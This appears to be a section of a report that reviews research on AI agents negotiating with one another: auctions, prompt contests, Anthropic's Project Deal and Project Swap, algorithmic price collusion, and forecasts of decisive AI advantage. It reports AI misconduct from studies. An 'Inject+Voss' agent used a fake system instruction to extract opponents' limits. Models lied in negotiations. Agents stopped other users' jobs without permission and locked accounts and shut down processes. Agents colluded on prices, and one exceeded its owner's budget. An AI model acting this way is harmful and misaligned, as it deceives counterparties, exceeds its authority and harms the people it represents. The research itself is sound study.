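In another setting, two agents exchanged units of two resources. Each knew either which resource the other valued more (coarse information) or the other's exact values (full information). GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7 percent of the maximum with coarse information to 90.8 percent with full information. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with full information.

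A negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 illustrates how this can happen. With coarse information, they exchanged two units of each resource, which gave the largest possible total gain. With full information, one agent knew from the exact values how much it could take while still leaving the other better off than without a deal. It gave one unit and received two, which increased its own gain but reduced the total to 75 percent of the maximum.

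Although the total falls, the agent that got the better terms does better than it would under the even exchange. The agents had no money they could use to share a larger total. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to gain at the first agent's expense, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's gains as the second agent by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and lowered the first agent's gains by 22.5 points.

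Models that had found poor trades with coarse information often did better with more detail. Claude Sonnet 5's total gains rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent across all the markets, despite what happened in the example. With ten resources to exchange instead of two, full information helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol.

The largest losses came in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and each pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. With coarse information, the agents knew the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. Full information cut Claude Opus 5.5's total gains from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4 to 62.1 percent.

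According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, private information can prevent worthwhile trades, but disclosing it can also cause trades to fail. When a buyer and a seller know each other's limits, the auction can resemble the Nash demand game, in which both may claim too much and get no second chance. With full information, sellers asked for prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. In markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades, which left both buyers and sellers worse off.

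The auction losses also occurred between different models. Erdogan and colleagues paired four models from different companies in all six combinations, and full information lowered the auction gains in every one, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

A mediator changed the effect of disclosure in the resource exchange. When it proposed trades that maximised the total gain, which either agent could refuse, full information led to nearly the best possible results. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full information.

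### One agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study in the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared teams in which each user had an agent with a single agent that served all the users. Both arrangements used the same model, so differences in ability can't explain the results. The agents had to share a limited resource, rather than haggle over prices, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The single agent generally produced better results for the group.

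In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computation. In one scenario, the budget was 100 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), but their jobs needed 288 million. Across all scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they couldn't.

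Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs where this happened usually had a higher total value, though the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk could be worse off.

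In another setting, assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before receiving it. The researchers reran failed negotiations by Opus 5 teams and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73.1 percent of the negotiations succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when they were rerun without it.

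These look more like failures of procedure than conflicts between the users' interests. Better instructions could fix some of them without replacing the team with a single agent. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single agent without those instructions reached 84.3 percent.

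A single agent resembles the joint successor described earlier, since it acts for everyone and has no rival to bargain with. But the simulated users described their needs honestly, whereas real users who knew that the agent favoured urgent jobs would have a reason to exaggerate their urgency. The experiment also measured results for the group and did not require that every user do at least as well as with a separate agent, so a researcher whose jobs ranked low on the shared list might reasonably refuse to join.

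## Experiments: contests between models and between prompts

In February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents in an online negotiation competition at MIT. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes the design. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so all had the same underlying ability, and any consistent difference in their results came from the prompts.

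### One model, 197 prompts

The entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp and then submitted agents for a preliminary round over a used table. After seeing the results, they revised their prompts for the final round, in which 197 agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a used chair. The contracts covered several issues, so an agent could concede an issue worth little to it in return for one worth more.

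Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. That made 38,612 negotiations over the chair and the same number over each contract. Including the preliminary round, there were 180,098 negotiations.

| Negotiation | Number of agents | Average deal rate | Lowest agent's rate | Highest agent's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 254 | 75% | 9% | 96% |
| Chair | 197 | 68% | 40% | 86% |
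| Employment contract | 197 | 69% | 44% | 84% |
| Rental contract | 197 | 63% | 39% | 87% |

Roughly a third of the final negotiations failed, compared with 1.1 percent in Liang and Xu's self-play experiments. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The MIT agents had an alternative, such as a shop that sold the same chair, and were reminded in their instructions that they could walk away. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model even in 2024. Still, the result shows that equally capable agents can fail often when different people have told them how to bargain.

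### Warm agents and dominant agents

To find out which kinds of prompt worked, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then estimated how results changed with each trait while holding the other constant.

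Warm agents reached more deals in both price and contract negotiations. They got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more. In the contract negotiations, the additional deals more than made up for the worse terms, so warm agents earned more points overall.

The scoring of the rental contract shows why it made sense to concede something to reach a deal. An agent that failed to agree got 500 points. Agents averaged 1,900 points across all negotiations, including failures, and 63 percent of negotiations succeeded, so an average deal must have been worth about 2,720 points to each side. An agent that raised its deal rate from 63 to 68 percent would score slightly more on average even if it accepted 5 percent fewer points in every deal.

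One entrant called an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

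These results don't prove that adding warmth to a prompt would improve it. The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who made them warmer may also have written better prompts in other ways. The competition also judged agents partly on the impression they left on the other side, so entrants had a reason to write politer prompts than a purely selfish principal would.

Even so, the 157 entrants who submitted agents in both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant, on average, after the first results came out. Each entrant might hope to gain from a tougher agent, but more deals fail when both sides are tougher. This is a mild version of the problem in Chicken, where a driver gains by going straight only if the other driver swerves.

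Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, expects warmth to matter most between parties with similar bargaining power. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports his reasoning that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it badly. A party with good alternatives can leave, but equal ability doesn't guarantee good alternatives, so the argument applies to peers only when both have them.

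### Tricks that work on machines

Some entrants used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions for the other side's model in an ordinary message. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, with a promise that the sender would not see the answers. Many opponents complied. If an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation coach Chris Voss.

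Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, although its opponents ran on the same model, so equal general ability did not protect them from being outwitted. In the theory of private information, a party reveals its limit only if doing so is in its interest, but these opponents revealed theirs because the model tends to follow instructions. Inject+Voss would lose most of its advantage against a model that resisted the trick, and GPT-4o-mini is old enough that its weakness is little evidence of how easily current models would fall for it.

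The trick also made a bad impression on opponents, whose ratings put Inject+Voss in the bottom 12 percent on that measure. Agents in the competition had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a bad impression couldn't hurt them in later ones, but it might in a market where agents met repeatedly.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", won because its prompt made the model prepare. Before negotiating, the model wrote out an analysis of its own goals, the importance of each issue, the point at which it should walk away, and what the other side probably wanted. The prompt also told the model to hide this analysis from its opponent. NegoMate earned the most points of any agent across the contract negotiations and left the second-best impression.

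Negotiation textbooks have recommended this kind of preparation for decades, but few people would do it thoroughly before each of several hundred negotiations. Newer models often reason without being told to before they answer, so a prompt like NegoMate's would probably give them a smaller advantage.

### Ranking models by the shares they win

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test built at Yale, compares models instead of prompts. The researchers started with 326 models and removed those that couldn't reliably walk away when no worthwhile deal existed or complete a job negotiation correctly. After adding newer models, they had 13. The models negotiated over the price of a service, a job offer and a licence for intellectual property. Each side's preferences and alternatives were private, and the two sides had six rounds to agree.

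Every model met every other model six times in each role. Chess ratings count only wins, draws and losses, but a negotiation can end with any division, so the researchers built a ranking method that uses the exact shares. It gives each model a skill score. If A's score is a and B's score is b, A's expected share of the surplus is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

with further adjustments for who spoke first and for any advantage that the scenario gave to one role. Two models with the same score should split the surplus evenly once these advantages are removed. A lead of 0.1 gives A an expected 52.5 percent, a lead of 0.5 gives 62.2 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73.1 percent.

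In the negotiations over jobs and licences, several leading models performed too similarly for the method to tell them apart. In the price negotiation, GPT-5 was clearly ahead, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 lagged.

The researchers also gave the models extra software that tracked the other side's apparent preferences and planned each round. It helped the weaker models much more than the leading ones. ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh place in the negotiations over jobs and licences, and GPT-5's lead in the price negotiation shrank. Two systems with unequal models may therefore be close to peers if the weaker model has better software around it.

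A highly ranked model can still waste much of the available surplus when it bargains with an equal. In a separate job negotiation, the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and compared the results with those of 23 pairs of business students. The table shows the total surplus as a percentage of the maximum.

| Pair | Without extra software | With extra software |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 87.4 | – |
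| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leading models in the contests over jobs and licences, but two copies of it created less value together than two students did. A contest rewards a model for taking a larger share than its opponent, which is partly a different skill from finding terms that suit both.

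### GPT-5 against trained students

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with students finishing a negotiation course at a business school. In a balanced sample of 68 sessions over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus and the students took 39.7 percent. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its lead may come from that role. Nobody measured what the students would have got as buyers.

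The second negotiation, over a job offer, avoided this problem by having students play both roles. The students had just received lessons on bargaining over several issues at once, while GPT-5 had the extra planning software. The students took 53.8 percent and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent. With only 40 sessions in the main analysis, this gap could easily be due to chance. Several generations of models have since overtaken GPT-5, so the result is better evidence of when AI systems reached the level of trained students than of how well they negotiate now.

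### Lies and arithmetic

Two models can win similar shares and still behave very differently. Language models acting as judges read the PieArena transcripts without knowing which models had negotiated, and the researchers checked a sample of their judgments against human judgments. By this measure, the lie rate was 11.3 percent for Grok 4, 33.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 39.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

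Models often lied more when only a price was at stake. OpenAI's o4-mini had a lying rate of 6.4 percent in negotiations over several issues and 46.8 percent in the price negotiation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling depends more on claims nobody can check, such as a rival quote or an urgent deadline.

In Fearon's model, claims that involve no risk or sacrifice have no effect, because a rational listener ignores them. In PieArena, the side that lied more got slightly more of the surplus, with a difference of one standard deviation in how much the two sides lied going with a gain of about 1.9 percentage points. Models that the judges rated as having a better reputation tended to get less. A good reputation did not guarantee honesty, though. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 had the best reputations, but GPT-5.2 lied in about a third of cases.

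The models differed even more in arithmetic. GPT-5.2 made every calculation correctly and Grok 4 got 93.5 percent right, but Grok 3 got only 15.3 percent right and GPT-4.1 only 5.4 percent. Grok 3's negotiating results were still middling, so a principal who looked only at its deals might not notice that it usually miscalculated what they were worth. Most models almost always avoided deals that were worse than walking away, but ERNIE-4.5 avoided them only 95 percent of the time.

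### How much a small advantage is worth

PieArena can't fully show whether a slightly better negotiator wins a slightly larger share or a much larger one, because its skill scores come from the shares themselves and its formula assumes that the expected share rises smoothly with skill. Answering the question would require a separate measure of ability, but the obvious candidates predict poorly. Grok 3 was far worse at arithmetic than at bargaining, and Liang and Xu found that a model's developer was a better predictor of who would gain than its capability was.

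The MIT competition gives some idea of how much results vary with instructions when all the agents use the same model. In the chair negotiation, agents averaged $27.64 each, counting failed deals as zero. The standard deviation was $4.59, so most agents were within about a sixth of the average. But the worst agent averaged $9.80 and the best $49.13. Most differences in instructions therefore had little effect, though a few had a large one.

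A price difference can understate a stronger agent's advantage. In experiments described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, AI agents haggled over consumer goods, and buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than if the agents had been equally capable. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $900 for a laptop, the buyer will pay no more than $1,000, and equal agents would settle on $950. A price 2 percent higher is $969, which cuts the buyer's share of the surplus (the $100 between their limits) from 50 to 31 percent. If the limits were $450 and $1,450, the same $19 would cut the buyer's share only from 50 to 48.1 percent.

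The weaker agent's principal can lose more through a mistake. In the same experiments, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent paid $900, which was $400 over budget. Facing an equally capable opponent would not have prevented this, because the agent failed to keep to its own principal's limit.

What looks like superior skill may come partly from habits that a model shows even against itself. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a study of which of five leading models does best, almost certainly the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues described earlier, which also had five models and 15,000 negotiations. In that tournament, OpenAI's o3 got 77 percent of the surplus as a seller overall and 68 percent against a copy of itself, so most of its lead over an even split doesn't require a weaker opponent.

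### Choosing a model as a game

Principals who know how models perform against each other can choose between them strategically. Researchers study this choice as an *empirical meta-game*. They let every model bargain with every other, put the average results in a table, and treat each principal's choice of model as a single move. In an equilibrium, no principal could gain by switching models while the others keep theirs.

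Liang and Xu's results for three companies' best models give a small example. Suppose each principal must use one model for both buying and selling. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro gets 54.3 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 57.0 percent as a seller, an average of 55.7 percent. Against Qwen3-Max, it averages 58.9 percent. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max both average less than half against Gemini. Gemini is therefore the best choice whatever the other principal uses, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to use it. Each principal then bargains against a copy of its own model and averages 50 percent, so neither has an advantage over the other.

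The outcome changes if principals can use different models for different roles. Qwen3-Max is the best buyer against all three sellers, and GPT-5.2 is the best seller against Qwen3-Max, leaving the buyer 59.1 percent. If everyone used Gemini, buyers would get 53.9 percent. Letting principals specialise would therefore help buyers at the sellers' expense, even though both sides could choose from the same models.

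Other tables may have no single best choice. If each of three models beat one rival and lost to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, then in equilibrium principals would choose at random, and the market would remain a mixture of models. A new release could also change the equilibrium, because the model that is best against today's opponents may do badly against the new one.

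## Observation: markets with real goods and deployed agents

Principals can choose between models strategically only if they know how well each one bargains. In Anthropic's Project Deal, 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings without knowing that some of the agents ran on a weaker model.

### Four versions of one market

Anthropic set up the market in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where a program picked an agent at random for each turn to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents could not consult the volunteers. Each volunteer had $100 to spend and later received it as a gift card,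 adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

Anthropic ran four independent versions of the market in parallel:

| Run | Model behind each agent | Did people exchange the goods? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal chances | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with equal chances | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 | No |

Opus 4.5 was then Anthropic's frontier model and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. The volunteers learned which run counted only after they had answered a survey about all four, so they had a reason to take each result seriously.

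In Run A, the agents closed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. Every agent used the same model, so the bargaining was between peers. The volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings hovered around 4. This suggests that people found the deals acceptable, but it doesn't show that the agents split each surplus evenly, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average 4.

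Some trades showed how little the agents knew about their owners. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another arranged a day with a colleague's dog at no charge, and made up a story about moving into a new home while negotiating. The two people still met with the dog as arranged.

### What the stronger model gained

To measure the model's effect on prices, Anthropic compared 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Together, these differences imply that an item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, which is a quarter of the average price of $20.05.

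In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 using Opus and $38 using Haiku. There was a similar gap in the sale of a lab-grown ruby. Opus asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained. Part of Opus's advantage therefore came from setting a higher opening price and attracting competing bids, and a test with one buyer and one seller would miss the effect of those bids.

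Opus also completed about two more deals per person. The price estimates may overstate its skill at haggling, because the agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have found better opportunities. A better price is worth the same to the principal whether the agent found a better buyer or persuaded a poor one to pay more.

People hardly seemed to notice the difference. On average, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few people it could also reflect a real preference for the stronger agent, so the survey is weak evidence that nobody could tell the difference.

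Anthropic showed the volunteers the results of all four runs before asking them to rank them. This contradicts Baronchelli's (2026) explanation of the result in *Who governs the swarm?*, which is that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. An ordinary customer sees only one result and would have even less chance of noticing a weak agent.

The volunteers were also unusual because they worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Anthropic suspected that they were abnormally willing to let AI play an influential role in their lives. They were trading with colleagues, and one told Claude that it was important to seem nice and not be a haggler. Strangers might bargain harder and complain more. Of the volunteers asked, 46 percent said they would pay for such an agent.

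### Project Swap and the limits of a short interview

Anthropic's sequel, Project Swap, tested more directly how well an agent understands its owner. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then searched an open trading floor for a book its owner would enjoy.

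Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often the agent put two of these books in the same order as its owner. The agents matched their owners on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but agents with this accuracy could still make many bad trades.

Suppose two agents agree to swap books because each thinks its owner will prefer the other book. If each agent is right 61 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both owners gain in only 37 percent of such swaps. One gains and the other loses in 48 percent, and both lose in 15 percent. Real agents could do better by choosing the trades they are most sure about.

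In Project Swap, Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents often had too little information about what a book was worth to the people they represented. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem addresses a different problem, in which each party knows its own valuation. Without that information, even two honest and equally capable agents would make bad swaps. Longer interviews might help them, but better haggling would not.

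The mechanism that allocates goods also has to receive good information about preferences. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) surveys trading systems from floor traders to AI agents and asks whether a market can allocate scarce goods well without making people reveal everything they know and want. Aldridge concludes that new technology has shifted the burden of the impossibility results without removing them, and that technical standards for commerce between agents still lack a layer for allocation.

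### Why a more capable model doesn't always gain

In Project Deal, the more capable model did better as both buyer and seller. But in Liang and Xu's simulations, Alibaba's top model was the weakest seller despite its high general ability. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Opus and Haiku come from the same company, which probably trained them to treat a buyer or seller in similar ways, and they differed greatly in ability. The effect of ability on prices should therefore be clear. Liang and Xu's top models came from different companies and were closer in ability, so differences in bargaining habits could decide the split. When they compared a stronger and a weaker model from OpenAI, the stronger one also did better.

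The results for the two roles support this explanation. A habit of favouring buyers could account for the results of Alibaba's model, but a habit of favouring one side could not explain why Opus gained as both buyer and seller.

Neither of Anthropic's markets tested how agents cope with a large or hostile market. In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with agents on both sides, leading models produced good results in ideal settings but did worse as the market grew. Some agents fell for manipulation, and some favoured early offers over better ones, so a capable agent could lose to a less capable one that answered faster.

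### Whether instructions matter

Project Deal also seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where agents on the same model got very different results depending on their prompts. Some volunteers in Project Deal asked for friendly negotiation, while others wanted their agents to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and classify which instructions were aggressive. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either.

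The agents were not simply ignoring their instructions. One volunteer asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent used it in every listing and offer.

One reason for the conflict is that Project Deal could not have detected a modest effect. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 78 percent of the time. This implies a margin of error of about $4 either way. Aggressive instructions might therefore have saved buyers as much as $3 per item, which is more than they saved by having Opus. Each person in Run A took part in about five deals, whereas each agent in the final round at MIT bargained over the chair 392 times, so the MIT experiment could have detected much smaller differences.

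The winning prompt at MIT also made a small model prepare before it negotiated, whereas volunteers who told Claude to be tough specified only a negotiating style. Opus may already have been able to prepare without such a prompt.

Numbers in a prompt may matter more than tone. The aggressive sellers' higher asking prices were also instructions, and they accounted for almost all of the extra $6, although these sellers may have owned more valuable things. This would fit Liang and Xu's finding that an agent's stated patience changed the split. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in tension with a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in which people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance.

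Project Swap gives Anthropic's view better support, because the company reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But that result depends on how much the tested models differed from one another and how much the tested instructions did. Peers differ little in ability, so their principals' instructions and the habits their developers trained into them should account for more of the outcome.

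### Agents in commercial use

Companies have used AI agents in procurement for several years, but usually on only one side of the deal. When Walmart began using Pactum's agents, the suppliers' own staff negotiated with them. Such negotiations can show how people respond to a machine's offers, but even frequent agreement is not evidence of how equally capable AI systems would bargain with each other.

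A company may use an agent even if a skilled person would get better terms. In their analysis of the economics of agents that search, negotiate and transact for people, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. Suppose a purchasing manager could save $200 on a small contract by spending four hours on it, at a cost to the company of $240. An agent that saves only $100 is the better choice if it costs a few dollars to run. Small contracts are therefore a natural place to start using agents, even ones that are not especially good bargainers.

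According to MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), a platform built by a student team can cut the time farmers and food buyers need to reach a deal from days to 22 seconds. That speed helps anyone selling fresh fruit, but it doesn't show whether farmers or buyers get the better price.

Agents that face people can also fail in ways that reveal little about how they would treat each other. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom persuaded an AI agent to give away its entire stock, including a live fish and a PlayStation 5. A copy of the agent might never have tried the journalists' arguments, or might have fallen for them just as easily.

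People can also be the weaker side. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products and papers. The assistants favoured descriptions written by language models over those written by people, and did so more than human judges did. If most buyers used such assistants, a seller without an agent could lose sales before bargaining began.

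Putting an agent on each side creates difficulties that one-sided systems avoid. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and answers, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Some of the experiments gave Claude agents conflicting goals. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the research, says that agents that were better at carrying out tasks could make matters worse because they locked accounts and shut down processes before working out where the conflict came from, which in Fearon's terms means they started to fight without first looking for a bargain.

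Developers may also decide how hard their agents should bargain. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they represent a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents to negotiate on customers' behalf. If rival developers made different choices, equally capable agents would bargain by different standards of fairness.

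### Pricing algorithms that cooperate without talking

Sellers that set prices by software can reach an understanding without exchanging offers. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,500 a day until its rival responds, and after that both earn $600. If the rival takes a day to respond, the undercutter gains $500 on the first day and loses $400 on every later one, compared with keeping the high price, so it is behind by the end of the third day. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the undercutter gains only about $20 before it starts losing money. Fast responses leave little to gain from undercutting, and two algorithms that learn this can keep prices high without being programmed to.

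Algorithmic pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad and colleagues had no record of which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Stations with local competitors earned higher margins after they seemed to have adopted the software, but stations without competitors did not. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and only after about a year. That delay suggests that the algorithms had to learn not to undercut each other. The two stations' algorithms were roughly equally capable, but the buyers were human motorists, who paid the higher prices and had no part in the algorithms' tacit coordination.

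In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, which Baronchelli also describes, simple learning algorithms consistently set prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models. Instructions mattered here too. Small, harmless-looking changes to their wording changed how far prices rose, perhaps because the sellers met repeatedly and a slightly more cautious first response could shape everything that followed.

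Anthropic's 2026 experiments extend this to newer models. According to 冷眸's summary, Claude agents colluded on prices through public signals even when they could not communicate directly. Agents built on the same model also behaved much alike, which would make it easier for each to guess how the others would respond. Such similarity helps agents settle on the same equilibrium, but here customers pay higher prices as a result. All these experiments took place in simulated markets, so they show that collusion is possible but not how common it is.

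Groups of agents can also develop a convention that none of them would favour alone. In an experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, language-model agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as their partner. Whole populations settled on one name, and could strongly prefer it even when no agent had preferred it alone. So testing each agent separately would not reveal which terms a market of agents will come to treat as normal.

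Algorithms that respond to each other don't always settle on prices that benefit their owners. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text, based on each other's. If one program sets its price slightly below the other's, and the other sets its price a quarter above the first's, both prices rise by almost a quarter each round. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the price climb to $23,698,655.93.

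## Forecasts and measurements: will AI systems of equal ability exist?

Future AI systems may not be as evenly matched as the two booksellers' programs were. If one system gets far enough ahead, it can take what it wants, and the others have little left to bargain with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination (summarised in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

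The holder could use this advantage to form a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought one would probably form eventually, partly because human societies have already grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into chiefdoms, city-states and nation states.

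### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months matters more when AI improves faster. Suppose AI systems A and B improve along the same path, with B three months behind. A is always about 1.4 times as capable as B if ability doubles every six months, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

Suppose A and B might fight over 100 units of computing capacity. Their odds of winning match this ratio, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. In Fearon's model, A rejects any share smaller than what it expects from the fight.

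| Time for ability to double | A's ability relative to B's | A's chance of winning | Least A would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 | 59% | 49 units |
| Two months | 2.8 | 74% | 64 units |
| One month | 8 | 89% | 79 units |
| Two weeks | 90 | 99% | 89 units |

An even split is still possible when ability doubles every six months, but when it doubles every two weeks, B would lose more by fighting than by giving up everything, so A can set the terms. With these costs, A refuses an even split once it is more than 1.5 times as capable as B.

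The slower rates in the table have some basis in research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses Eth and Davidson's estimate that recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months. If AI systems took over AI research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months. But doubling the computing power does not necessarily make a system twice as capable, and general ability may not translate directly into success in a fight. If A's odds of winning were the square root of its lead, for example, a 90-fold lead would give it a 90 percent chance of winning instead of 99.

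### When AI improves AI

The best-known argument for very rapid progress is that AI systems could improve themselves. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a bond to illustrate the difference between a single improvement and a lasting feedback loop. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year has raised their income once. If they keep reinvesting the interest, their investment grows exponentially.

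Yudkowsky tests whether a feedback loop is strong by imagining a sudden gain and asking how much it would speed up further gains. Engineers at the chip company Intel use computers to design better computers, but Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years in the future would hardly help them, because the engineers would still think at human speed. They might double the power of their chips in 17 months instead of 18.

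The loop would be much stronger if the researchers themselves were software running on the chips they designed:

1. The first doubling takes 18 months.
2. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of research takes them nine calendar months.
3. The following doubling takes four and a half months, and so on. Every further doubling, however many there are, fits within 36 months of the start.

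Let y be the research time the software researchers have experienced, in units that make computer speed eʸ. Since they experience time at that speed, dy/dt = eʸ. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. Physical limits would stop the process before then, and Yudkowsky presented it as an illustration, not a realistic forecast.

In the model, a constant lag can matter more as time passes, because speed is inversely proportional to the time left before C. If B starts the same process three months after A, A is 1.25 times as fast as B a year before A reaches its limit, 4 times as fast a month before, and 14 times as fast a week before.

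The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that a loop in which each improvement helps the next need not accelerate growth. He also objected that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AI systems would not take off like this, and that if returns were weak enough, progress under the loop would be slower than before. They disagreed about how much each improvement would help with the next, which the equation assumes without explaining.

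### A lead that grows through the economy

A lead could also become permanent without any sudden leap in intelligence. In what Sytsma calls a *decisive economic advantage*, the leader's economy grows faster because it is already ahead, until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The leader can then demand a larger share in a bargain if it has better alternatives to a deal or can wait longer, though this advantage does not give it the power to coerce others.

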